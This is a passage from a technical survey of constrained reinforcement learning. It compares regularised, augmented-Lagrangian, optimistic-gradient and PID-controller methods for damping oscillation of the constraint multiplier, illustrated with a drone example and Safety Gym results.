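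A frozen policy can't adapt when the machine or its surroundings change. Luo and colleagues found that chillers lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and mineral deposits build up, then recover suddenly after cleaning. Sensor readings also drift, then jump when someone recalibrates the sensors. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor used to check the water temperature limit, so the learner could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet a 45°F limit, and it learned to do so. If the policy had been frozen at that point and a technician had then corrected the sensors, the same setting would have produced water 2°F over the limit. A learner that retrains daily can adapt, although it too may exceed the limit until it has enough new data.

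The training history still matters after a policy is frozen. In the corner example, 13 of the first 35 episodes exceeded the limit, so an engineer who stopped training at a random point in that period would have a 37% chance of freezing an unsafe policy. During learning, each policy lasts for one episode, but a frozen policy would stay in use for the machine's whole working life. The policy from episode 8 cuts the corner 66% of the time. The policy from episode 24 is safe but earns only 0.42, compared with 0.58 for the best safe policy.

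Engineers can save many policies and test them before choosing one. Flageat and colleagues suggest ranking them by average reward minus a multiple of the spread between runs. With a multiple of 1, a policy with an average of 95 and a spread of 5 scores 90, ahead of one with an average of 100 and a spread of 20, which scores 80. To rank policies by safety, engineers would add the spread to the average cost.

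Choosing the policy with the lowest average cost in testing tends to underestimate its true cost. Suppose 35 saved policies all have a true expected cost of 10, with a standard deviation of 5 between episodes, and an engineer tests each for 20 episodes. The lowest of the 35 averages will typically be about 7.6 by luck, so the engineer needs to test the chosen policy again on new episodes before relying on the figure.

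## Damping the oscillation with regularisation

In the game $\min_x \max_y \, xy$, plain gradient steps circle the solution at zero and drift slowly outwards. A small pull towards zero reverses the drift. Suppose both variables also shrink by a fraction $\eta\tau$ at every step, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the pull:

$$x_{k+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,x_k - \eta y_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,y_k + \eta x_k.$$

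The cross terms cancel as before, and each step multiplies the distance from the solution by

$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2}.$$

This factor is below 1 when $\eta(1+\tau^2) < 2\tau$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.2$, the distance falls to about 0.22 times its starting value in 100 steps. Without the pull, it grows to 1.64 times that value. At this step size, a pull weaker than about $\tau = 0.05$ would not stop the drift.

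The shrinking has the same effect as adding a term, called a regulariser, of $\frac{\tau}{2}(x^2 - y^2)$ to the game. The best step size for a given $\tau$ is $\tau/(1+\tau^2)$, which multiplies the distance by $1/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$ per step. A weak regulariser therefore works slowly, and the number of steps needed grows like $1/\tau^2$ as $\tau$ shrinks.

In this game, regularisation adds no bias because it pulls towards the solution. In a CMDP the solution isn't known in advance, so regularisation has to pull the policy and the multiplier towards some other point, and they settle slightly away from the solution.

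### The regularised updates

Ding and colleagues proposed a regularised primal-dual method for known problems with a single constraint. Müller and colleagues extended it to several constraints and to systems the learner has to explore. With one cost, the regularised Lagrangian is

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big) + \tau\left(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\right),$$

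where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \ln \pi(a_h|s_h)\right].$$

Entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and highest for one that picks every action with equal probability. The policy still maximises $L_\tau$, so the entropy term now adds a small bonus for randomness. The multiplier minimises $L_\tau$, so the term $\frac{1}{2}\lambda^2$ discourages large values of $\lambda$.

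The updates then become

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)^{1-\eta\tau}\, e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \big[(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c(\pi_k) - d)\big]_{0}^{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

Here $Q_k$ also includes $\tau$ times the entropy of the later steps, and the last bracket keeps the multiplier between 0 and a cap $\lambda_{\max}$. The factor $1-\eta\tau$ from the $xy$ game appears in both rules. In the policy rule it pulls the action probabilities towards equality, and in the multiplier rule it pulls $\lambda$ towards zero.

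Ding and colleagues' version also keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum, which requires solving a small optimisation problem at each update. Müller and colleagues changed the proof so that the simple formula is enough. Each episode then takes about as much computing as in the plain primal-dual method, and less than solving a linear program would.

Damping works as intended for the drone at the corner. With $\eta = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.1$ and the same starting point as in the undamped run, the expected cost peaks at 0.65 in episode 8, falls to 0.18 in episode 21, rises only to 0.53 in episode 34 and falls only to 0.25 in episode 46. By episode 200 it has settled to within about 0.01 of its final value, while the undamped run keeps swinging between 0.03 and 0.66.

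### A steady policy that breaks the limit

The final value is 0.37, however, and the limit is 0.3. The multiplier rule shows why. The multiplier stands still only when the upward push from the violation balances the downward pull:

$$V_c(\pi) - d = \tau\lambda.$$

In the example, $\lambda$ settles at about 0.655, so the drone exceeds the limit by $0.1 \times 0.655 \approx 0.066$ in every episode. Over 3,500 episodes, the strong violation is roughly 230, compared with about 300 for the undamped run. Damping removed nearly all the variability between episodes but only about a quarter of the violation.

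Weaker regularisation reduces the excess but damps the swings much more slowly. With $\tau = 0.01$, the drone settles at an expected cost of 0.306, but near the solution the swings take about 3,000 episodes to halve even with the best step size, compared with about 34 in the run above. Reducing the bias tenfold therefore makes damping take nearly a hundred times as long, in line with the $1/\tau^2$ rule.

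The excess is constant, so an engineer can correct for it by giving the algorithm a stricter limit. With a limit of 0.23 and $\tau = 0.1$, the drone settles just under 0.30. Müller and colleagues mention a similar shift, small enough to vanish over a long run, as a way to make most episodes strictly safe. The right shift depends on $\lambda$, which the engineer doesn't know in advance.

### Why the policy settles, and how slowly

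The proof follows a single number, the potential $\Phi_k$, which measures how far the current policy and multiplier are from the regularised solution $(\pi_\tau, \lambda_\tau)$:

$$\Phi_k = \sum_{s,h} P_{\pi_\tau}[s_h = s]\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\tau(\cdot|s),\, \pi_k(\cdot|s)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda_\tau - \lambda_k)^2.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions and is zero only when they are equal. The sum weights each state by how often the target policy visits it. For a known system, Müller and colleagues show that

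$$\Phi_{k+1} \le (1-\eta\tau)^k\, \Phi_1 + C\,\frac{\eta}{\tau},$$

up to logarithms, with $C$ a constant that depends on the problem and the cap. The first term is the shrinking from the $xy$ game. The second is a floor, because every step also overshoots a little, so $\eta$ has to be much smaller than $\tau$.

A small potential means that the current policy behaves like the regularised solution. Its reward and cost then differ from that solution's by at most $H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k}$. What remains is the gap between the regularised and the true solution. For $A$ actions, this gap is at most $\tau H \ln A$ for reward, and for cost it is at most

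$$\tau\lambda_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}\left(\frac{H^2}{\xi} + \tau H \ln A\right).$$

The cap $\lambda_{\max}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. To reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, the cap has to grow like $1/\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ has to shrink like $\varepsilon^2$. The proof then guarantees this error only after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates, which Müller and colleagues acknowledge is slow.

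On an unknown system, the learner replaces the true values with optimistic estimates of the reward, the cost and the future entropy. The entropy needs an exploration bonus too, because it depends on which states the policy will reach. Uncertainty about the system adds another term to the potential, which the step size has to keep small. For a run of $K$ episodes, the theorem sets

$$\tau = K^{-1/7}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\xi}{H^2}\,K^{-5/7}, \qquad \lambda_{\max} = \frac{H}{\xi}\,K^{1/14},$$

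when there is one constraint. The term $\tau\lambda_{\max}$ then shrinks only like $K^{-1/14}$, and adding it up over $K$ episodes gives $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$. This is the order of both the strong regret and the strong violation. It was the first proof that an efficient primal-dual method can't keep breaking the limit by a fixed amount forever, which Efroni and colleagues had left as an open question.

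The bound is weak in practice. Ignoring constants, the error per episode is $K^{-1/14}$, or 0.37 for a million episodes and 0.23 for a billion. The recommended settings are also very conservative. For 4,000 episodes of 5 steps and a Slater gap of 1, they give $\tau \approx 0.31$ and $\eta \approx 0.0001$, so $(1-\eta\tau)^k$ falls only to 0.88 by the end of the run.

Müller and colleagues therefore chose the settings for their simulation by trial and error. The plain algorithm had kept breaking the limit on the random problem with five states and five actions. On the same problem, the damped version's swings died out and its policy approached the best safe one. Only $\tau$ changed the size of the swings. Another damped version, which fully recomputes its policy for every multiplier, did about equally well but needs more computation. These results are good evidence that damping works on a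 tiny problem with a hand-picked $\tau$, but they don't test the settings that the theorem covers.

### A curved penalty: OptAug-CMDP

A year earlier, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues had removed the cancellation with a different tool, the augmented Lagrangian. Their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, penalises the square of the cost term instead of the cost itself. In each episode it looks for the policy that maximises

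$$V_r(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\eta_k}\big[\lambda_k + \eta_k\,(V_c(\pi) - d)\big]_+^2$$

under optimistic estimates, and then sets $\lambda_{k+1} = [\lambda_k + \eta_k(V_c(\pi_k) - d)]_+$.

In the corner example, nothing in the ordinary Lagrangian holds the policy at the right mixture, even at the optimal multiplier of 0.6. With the squared term and $\eta_k = 5$, the best response to a multiplier of zero is to cut the corner with probability 0.42. The multiplier then rises to exactly 0.6, for which the best response is a probability of 0.3. The policy stays there, with no regularisation bias to correct.

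OptAug-CMDP's strong regret and strong violation are both of order $\sqrt{K}$, much better than $K^{0.93}$. But the learner must already know a policy that keeps cost strictly below the limit, and by how much. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues consider this realistic because the policy need not perform well. For example, a race car that stays well inside the track may be arbitrarily slow. The learner must also run this policy for a pre-training period whose length grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin can quadruple the number of episodes. Pre-training is safe, but the exploration that follows is optimistic and can still exceed the limit.

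The other drawback is computing time. A squared total doesn't split into separate amounts for each step, so the planner can't work backwards from the last step. OptAug-CMDP instead uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly replaces the curved objective with a straight-line approximation, solves the resulting ordinary decision problem and mixes the answer into the current plan. The number of such problems in episode $k$ is at most of order

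$$\frac{\eta_k}{\epsilon_k}\, S^2 A H,$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $\epsilon_k$ the accuracy of the plan. In the theory, $\eta_k$ grows like $k^{2.5}$ after pre-training, and $\epsilon_k$ shrinks at the same rate. The bound therefore grows like $k^5$, and the tenth episode may take 100,000 times as many problems as the first. The 2023 work describes the subroutine as efficient, and it does avoid linear programs. In 2024, Müller and colleagues wrote that the algorithm lacks the desired computational efficiency, which seems the fairer description for long runs.

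### A multiplier without memory

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, obtained $\sqrt{K}$ bounds on both strong measures with neither a regulariser nor a known safe policy. They changed the multiplier rule. After each episode, the multiplier takes one of only two values:

$$\lambda_k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the optimistic cost of } \pi_k \text{ is within the limit,} \\ (H+1)/\xi & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

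The plain multiplier causes the cycle because it adds up past violations. The new one depends only on the current policy, so it avoids this cause of oscillation even though it switches between two extremes.

At the corner, the multiplier's high value is $2/0.3 \approx 6.7$. Going over the limit by 0.1 then gains 0.06 in reward but incurs a penalty of 0.67. Staying 0.1 under the limit incurs no penalty but gives up 0.06 in reward. The policy's score therefore peaks only at the best safe policy. Stradi and colleagues prove in general that no policy can score higher than $\pi^*$ once the multiplier has responded to it. An unsafe episode can no longer offset a poor one by scoring above $\pi^*$, so the weak and strong totals agree up to estimation errors.

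Some movement remains. If the drone uses this multiplier with the plain policy update and $\eta = 0.05$, its expected cost climbs slowly to just over 0.3, drops to about 0.25 and climbs again. It exceeds the limit in one episode out of 11, by about 0.006. The ordinary multiplier at the same step size gives swings between 0.08 and 0.60. With $\eta = 0.5$, the cost would still drop to about 0.03 after each violation, so here the step size does control the size of the swing. (Stradi and colleagues use a more elaborate policy update, with exploration bonuses that let it cope with a changing objective.)

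The algorithm takes the Slater gap $\xi$ as an input, so the engineer needs to know how far inside the limit a policy can stay, but not which policy does so. The work is purely theoretical and includes no experiments measuring the remaining swings.

### Safety margins that shrink

If regularisation leaves a predictable excess cost, a stricter limit can absorb it. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* builds this idea into a primal-dual method called FlexDOME. In episode $k$ the algorithm aims for $d - m_k$ instead of $d$, where the margin $m_k$ shrinks over time. The step size and the regulariser shrink too:

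$$\eta_k = k^{-5/6}, \qquad \tau_k = k^{-1/6}, \qquad m_k \approx m_1 k^{-1/6},$$

with a slowly growing logarithmic factor in the margin. These settings don't depend on the planned number of episodes, unlike those of Müller and colleagues.

Once the margin is small enough, the violation in each episode satisfies

$$\big[V_c(\pi_k) - d\big]_+ \le \left[H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k} + \frac{4H}{\xi}\,\tau_k - m_k\right]_+.$$

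The first term is the distance from the regularised solution and the second is the bias. If the margin $m_k$ is at least as large as their sum, the episode is safe. Within that sum, the effect of the starting point fades like $k^{-1/2}$ and the overshoot from each update like $k^{-1/3}$, but the uncertainty about the system and the regularisation bias fade only like $k^{-1/6}$. The margin has to shrink at this slowest rate to keep covering them.

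Earlier methods with safety margins compared the total margin with the total violation, which again lets a safe episode offset an unsafe one. FlexDOME's margin has to cover the error in each late episode separately, which keeps the strong violation nearly constant. The margin also reduces reward in proportion to its size, so summing the $k^{-1/6}$ margin over $K$ episodes gives strong regret of order $K^{5/6}$.

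The margin shrinks as $k^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes about 64 times as many episodes. At the start it may be so large that no policy can meet the stricter limit, and the proof assumes the worst case until the margin has fallen to half the Slater gap. If the margin starts at ten times that size, falling that far takes about a million episodes.

The tests used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, and averaged five runs. FlexDOME's violations stayed near zero, while a plain primal-dual method and the uniform-PAC algorithm of Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues oscillated and kept accumulating violations. When the limit was fixed, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the uniform-PAC algorithm. Removing the regularisation brought back severe oscillations, so the margin alone was not enough to prevent them.

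These tests, however, used a margin $10^{-5}$ times the theoretical one, because the full margin was too conservative. The experiment therefore supports combining a small margin with damping, but provides little evidence about the schedule in the proof.

### Comparing the strong bounds

The table lists methods that learn an unknown finite-state system from a single stream of episodes. The figures for a million episodes ignore constants and logarithms, which can be large and differ between methods. The last column shows whether the guarantees cover the latest policy as well as the sequence as a whole.

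| Work | Strong regret | Regret order at a million episodes | Strong violation | Covers the latest policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (OptAug-CMDP) | $\sqrt{K}$ | 1,000 | $\sqrt{K}$ | No |
| Müller and colleagues (regularised) | $K^{0.93}$ | 370,000 | $K^{0.93}$ | Yes |
| Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues | $K^{6/7}$ | 140,000 | $K^{6/7}$ | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | $\sqrt{K}$ | 1,000 | $\sqrt{K}$ | No |
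| *Near-Constant Strong Violation* (FlexDOME) | $K^{5/6}$ | 100,000 | Nearly constant | Yes |

No entry is best in every column. FlexDOME has by far the smallest violation but gives up reward to achieve it, and the methods with the smallest regret don't guarantee that the policy settles.

Stradi and colleagues' method estimates transition probabilities to choose the multiplier, and the other methods plan with an estimated model of the system. Such estimation becomes impractical when there are very many states. *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* (2026) introduces APMPO, which represents large state spaces with a compact set of features and doesn't build a full model. Its strong bounds nearly match the best possible rate if some policy is safe with a margin. APMPO also has the first sublinear guarantees of this kind for problems with no such margin, which are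 difficult because the usual bound on the multiplier has the Slater gap in its denominator.

### How long until the latest policy is good

A run can satisfy a bound on strong violation and still end on a dangerous policy, while a proof about the policy in episode $K$ alone does not constrain behaviour in earlier episodes. Tran and colleagues point out that only a guarantee for every sufficiently late episode avoids both problems.

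For the final policy, theorists count the episodes needed to bring both the lost reward and the violation down to order $\varepsilon$. The regularised method of Müller and colleagues has an error of $K^{-1/14}$ after $K$ episodes, so it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-14}$ episodes, and halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many. The uniform-PAC algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ and FlexDOME $\varepsilon^{-6}$.

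Tran and colleagues kept the regularised updates and brought the figure down from $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to $\varepsilon^{-6}$ in the same setting. Most of the gain comes from the cap on the multiplier. In the earlier proof the cap had to grow as the target became stricter, which forced $\tau$ down to about $\varepsilon^2$. Tran and colleagues fix the cap at

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{2H\ln(eA)}{\xi}$$

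and show that the regularised solution's multiplier always stays strictly below it. The excess cost is then $\tau\lambda_\tau$, as it was for the drone, and $\tau$ only needs to be about as small as $\varepsilon$. With a larger $\tau$ the damping is stronger, so the policy settles sooner.

The figure of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ applies when the algorithm runs one new episode per update and reuses all its earlier data. If it collects a fresh batch for every update and discards the old ones, the figure is $\varepsilon^{-10}$. On a physical machine, where each episode causes wear, this difference is a strong reason to keep old data. The best known lower bound is $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so faster methods may still be possible.

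Tran and colleagues' method also works without a model of the transitions. It covers problems in which the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, so the number of episodes it needs depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. A compact formula represents the policy, and any error in it adds to the final error. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks or continuous commands, such as a drone's thrust.

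The number of episodes also depends on factors other than $\varepsilon$. In the full bound for reused data, it grows with $H^{16}$ and $1/\xi^6$ if the policy formula is exact. For 10-step episodes, $H^{16}$ alone is $10^{16}$. A bound like this shows which quantities make the problem hard and how design choices compare, but an engineer can't use it to plan a training run.

The experiment was again small. Tran and colleagues built an artificial problem simple enough that they could compute the best policy exactly, and ran 15,000 policy updates with and without regularisation. They plotted a single run for each way of collecting data, not an average over seeds. The undamped policy kept making larger swings, while the damped one soon levelled off. Regularisation also substantially reduced a separate measure of fluctuation within each run, computed over 30 seeds.

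### When the system is known

Lu and colleagues study an easier problem, in which the algorithm can evaluate any policy exactly. They count evaluations of the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the policy, instead of episodes. Their setting also has no fixed end, and later rewards and costs count for less.

They start from the observation that entropy makes the best policy for a given multiplier unique. For the drone with $\tau = 0.1$, the best response to a multiplier $\lambda$ is to cut the corner with probability

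$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 0.6)/0.1}}.$$

Without entropy, $q$ jumps from 1 to 0 as the multiplier passes 0.6, whereas with entropy it falls gradually, from 0.73 at a multiplier of 0.5 to 0.27 at 0.7. Only a multiplier of about 0.685 then gives $q = 0.3$, the best safe probability, so knowing the right multiplier is enough to find the right policy. A smaller $\tau$ makes the slope steeper, so the multiplier has to move in smaller steps.

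A simple algorithm solves for the best response almost completely before each multiplier update. With a regulariser on the multiplier as well, this takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations. Lu and colleagues show that a single policy update per multiplier update can be enough. If the multiplier moves slowly, so does the best response, and a policy that starts close to it can stay close. The single-update version needs $\varepsilon^{-5}$ evaluations, or $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ if the algorithm first solves accurately for the initial multiplier. With $n$ policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent becomes $2 + 3/2^n$, so a second update lowers it from 3.5 to 2.75.

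Two earlier results are stated in the same unit and also assume exact evaluation. Ding and colleagues' regularised method needs $\varepsilon^{-6}$ evaluations, and Müller and colleagues' needs $\varepsilon^{-10}$, although the second result is for fixed-length episodes. For an error of 0.1, these come to a million and ten billion, ignoring other factors, compared with about 3,200 for Lu and colleagues' single-update method. Unlike Lu and colleagues, Ding and colleagues also assume that the system can start in any state.

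These figures can't be compared with the $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes of Tran and colleagues. On a real machine, estimating one gradient accurately would take many episodes, and the learner would have to explore as well.

In tests on small problems with exactly known values, Lu and colleagues compared their single-update method with five others with guarantees for the final policy, including those of Ding and colleagues and Müller and colleagues. After a warm-up of 50 policy updates, their method reached near-zero error fastest and did not oscillate. They tuned every method by grid search and kept the best version whose final policy exceeded the limit by no more than 0.001, so a method could qualify even if its earlier policies had swung widely. The guarantee for their own method also applies to the end of the run, because the algorithm computes the policy it returns from the final multiplier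 after training.

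## Damping the oscillation with optimistic gradients and PID control

Regularisation keeps pulling after the swings have stopped, so the policy settles slightly away from the true solution. An optimistic gradient pulls only while something is still changing. Each update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which predicts the next gradient on the assumption that the latest change will repeat. In the game $\min_x \max_y \, xy$, the updates become

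$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,(2y_k - y_{k-1}), \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + \eta\,(2x_k - x_{k-1}).$$

The path bends inwards because of the second term in $2y_k - y_{k-1} = y_k + (y_k - y_{k-1})$. The first term gives the plain step, which is at right angles to the line to the solution. The second term is the latest change in $y$, roughly $\eta x_k$, so it moves $x$ by about $-\eta^2 x_k$. The same happens to $y$, and together these corrections move the point straight towards zero by a fraction $\eta^2$ of its distance. Plain steps move it outwards by only about half that fraction, so the net movement is inwards.

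After the first few steps, each update multiplies the distance by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}}$$

for steps up to one half. With $\eta = 0.1$ the factor is 0.995, and the distance falls to about 0.6 times its starting value in 100 steps, while plain updates increase it to 1.64 times. Regularisation with $\tau = 0.1$ would be equally fast at this step size. But the strength of the optimistic pull depends on the step. With $\eta = 0.01$, the same reduction takes about 10,000 steps, and above roughly 0.58 the updates diverge.

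### Extrapolating both the policy and the multiplier

ReLOAD, the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, applies this idea to a CMDP. In the notation of the plain updates, it becomes

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\, e^{\eta\,(2Q_k(s,a) - Q_{k-1}(s,a))},$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[\lambda_k + \eta\,(2V_c(\pi_k) - V_c(\pi_{k-1}) - d)\big]_+.$$

If the drone's expected cost rises from 0.50 to 0.57, the multiplier is updated as if the cost were already 0.64. Since $Q_k$ includes the cost weighted by the multiplier, the policy also responds early to a rising multiplier.

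With $\eta = 0.5$ and the usual starting point, the drone's cost peaks at 0.56 in episode 7, drops to 0.16 in episode 20 and peaks again at 0.42 in episode 34. It settles at 0.30, exactly on the limit. The regularised run took slightly longer to settle and ended at 0.37.

Moskovitz and colleagues use the $xy$ game as a counterexample to prove that extrapolating only the multiplier, which would conveniently leave the policy to a standard learning algorithm, does not guarantee convergence. With one optimistic side and one plain side at $\eta = 0.1$, the distance to the solution grows by about 0.5% in 100 steps, and the point moves in an almost closed loop without ever reaching the solution.

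When both sides use optimistic gradients, the last iterate provably converges for any fixed step size below one half. The proof assumes exact values for the rewards, costs and transition probabilities, so it doesn't cover exploration. It also covers only updates to the occupancy measure, so it doesn't apply to the policy update above, which works with action probabilities. The limit of one half assumes that the costs are scaled so that gradients change no faster than the variables.

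The result doesn't give the number of updates needed. A second theorem gives a geometric convergence rate, but it requires curvature that the plain Lagrangian lacks. Adding a regulariser would supply that curvature.

### ReLOAD with neural networks

Each update trains the neural network on a different sample of states, so subtracting the previous gradient would mix the change in the policy's value with the change of sample. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both it and the current network on the same new data. It also uses a trust region, which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

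On the two-state problem, where the plain method circles the solution, the neural-network version settled close to it, with some noise. Without the trust region, it failed to settle. Extrapolating the raw gradients worked nearly as well on this problem, since two samples from a problem with only two states are very similar, but it did worse on larger tasks. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the final policy was much farther from the solution when the value estimates were poor.

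In the game Catch, the paddle learned to wait on the right and move left only at the last moment, so it caught the ball and stayed within its limit. The main test used five simulated robot tasks whose limits cause plain methods to oscillate. The score is the task reward minus the product of the violation and an estimate of the optimal multiplier. The table gives averages over eight seeds, with standard errors for the scores. PID control, in the third column, adjusts only the multiplier.

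| Task and limited quantity | Plain score | PID score | ReLOAD score | Plain violation | ReLOAD violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, height | 355 ± 28 | 408 ± 13 | 549 ± 2 | 6 | 39 |
| Reacher, speed | 437 ± 32 | 429 ± 26 | 938 ± 3 | 117 | 210 |
| Walker, speed | 196 ± 58 | 300 ± 19 | 321 ± 49 | 151 | 153 |
| Quadruped, torque | −255 ± 24 | −232 ± 21 | −137 ± 56 | 558 | 615 |
| Humanoid, height | 93 ± 77 | 40 ± 67 | 114 ± 44 | 577 | 521 |

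ReLOAD's lead is clear on the first two tasks, but the error margins on the other three are wide. It also exceeded the limit by more than the plain method did on four of the five tasks. On Reacher, each unit of violation lowers the score by only about 0.11, so a high score there is weak evidence of safety. Its learning curves swing less, which is a separate benefit.

The PID baseline in this comparison may also have been poorly tuned. Moskovitz and colleagues used 0.95 and 0.9 as two of the controller's gains and attributed these values to the original work on the method, where they are smoothing factors for noisy data.

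### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, start from the observation that the ordinary multiplier, being a running total of past violations, is an integral controller. A badly tuned one typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind. Engineers usually combine the integral with a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. The combination is called PID control. For the multiplier, the rule is

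$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \partial_k\big]_+,$$

where $\Delta_k = V_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the current violation, $I_k = [I_{k-1} + \Delta_k]_+$ is the running total and $\partial_k = [V_c(\pi_k) - V_c(\pi_{k-1})]_+$ is the latest increase in cost. The three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, what remains is essentially the ordinary rule with step size $K_I$.

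The table shows the drone's first overshoot with $K_P = 2$ and no derivative term yet. $K_I$ is 0.5, as in the undamped run.

| Episode | Expected cost | Proportional term | Integral term | Next multiplier |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 17 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

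The proportional term raises the multiplier past 0.6 two episodes earlier than in the undamped run, so the cost peaks at 0.52 instead of 0.66. The term helps even more when the cost is falling, because it shrinks as the cost approaches the limit, and the multiplier starts to fall while the policy is still unsafe. The cost then drops only to 0.25 instead of 0.03, before rising to 0.32 and settling at 0.30.

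Once the cost is at the limit, the proportional term is zero, so the controller still needs the integral term to hold the multiplier at 0.6.

A derivative term with $K_D = 2$ lowers the first peak further, from 0.52 to 0.49, because it responds to the rise before much violation has accumulated. Stooke and colleagues apply the term only when costs increase, so it never slows a return to safety.

They also explain the damping mathematically. If the policy has a single parameter $x$ and the cost changes with slope $s$, small continuous updates satisfy

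$$\ddot{x} + (A + K_P s^2)\,\dot{x} + K_I s\,(V_c - d) = 0.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, where the bracket multiplying $\dot{x}$ acts as friction. The term $A$ comes from the curvature of the reward and cost, and is zero in the $xy$ game. Since $s^2$ is never negative, proportional control can only add friction. The squared penalty in OptAug-CMDP has a similar effect. The derivative term is harder to analyse and can cause instability. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of all three terms to future work.

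### PID control in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. The robots were a simple point, a car and Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. With the ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments.

On one of the harder Doggo tasks, a proportional gain of 1 with an integral gain of 0.01 removed the oscillation at each of four cost limits between 50 and 200. Raising the integral gain alone to 0.1 also removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward. The proportional term kept the multiplier fairly steady, so the policy could improve its reward in every update.

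The researchers measured safety by estimating the strong violation during training. In four environments, with four runs per setting, adding proportional control reduced this total over a wide range of integral gains, up to about 0.1. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in a Doggo task. It also slowed the rise in cost after the cost limit was raised from 10 to 35 partway through training, which would give a human supervisor more time to react.

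The right gains depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times as large, the optimal multiplier is too, so the gains have to grow with it. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With that change, learning curves were nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

### How the two methods are related

Without a derivative term, and while neither clipping at zero is active, the PID rule changes the multiplier by

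$$\lambda_{k+1} - \lambda_k = K_I \Delta_k + K_P\,(\Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1}).$$

If $K_P = K_I = \eta$, this is $\eta\,(2\Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1})$, the optimistic update for the multiplier. Proportional control therefore extrapolates only the multiplier's side of the game, and when the gains are equal, the lemma that optimism on one side is not enough applies to it.

A larger proportional gain can still make it converge. In the $xy$ game with $\eta = K_I = 0.1$ and $K_P = 0.5$, the distance falls below 15% of its starting value in 100 steps, even though the policy uses plain gradients. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest their lemma may be connected to the lack of a last-iterate guarantee for PID control. The $xy$ example shows the lemma doesn't rule out convergence when $K_P$ exceeds $K_I$.

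*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) applies the same kind of controller to constrained learning in general. The controller adjusts only the multiplier and treats the model's update as a black box, so an engineer can add it to an existing algorithm without changing how the policy learns. This is a practical advantage of PID control over ReLOAD.

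### Noise and tuning

Both methods respond to changes in cost, and changes are harder to estimate than levels. If two cost estimates have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the extrapolated cost $2V_c(\pi_k) - V_c(\pi_{k-1})$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{5}\,\sigma$, or about $2.2\sigma$. ReLOAD reduces this problem by evaluating its current and previous networks on the same data, because an error that both estimates share isn't amplified.

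The proportional term in a PID controller passes noise straight to the multiplier. With $K_P = 1$ and $K_I = 0.01$, it responds to a single noisy measurement 100 times as strongly as the integral term does. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the proportional signal with a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each update. If the errors are independent, this cuts the noise to 16% of its original size, but the smoothed signal then relies on data that are, on average, 19 updates old. For the drone, whose undamped cycle lasts about 35 episodes, the smoothed term would lag almost as badly as the integral and provide little damping.

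Each update also used 128 simulated steps from each of 104 parallel copies of the task, equivalent to about 13 full episodes. A single physical robot would have to run those episodes one after another, or use less data and accept a much noisier estimate.

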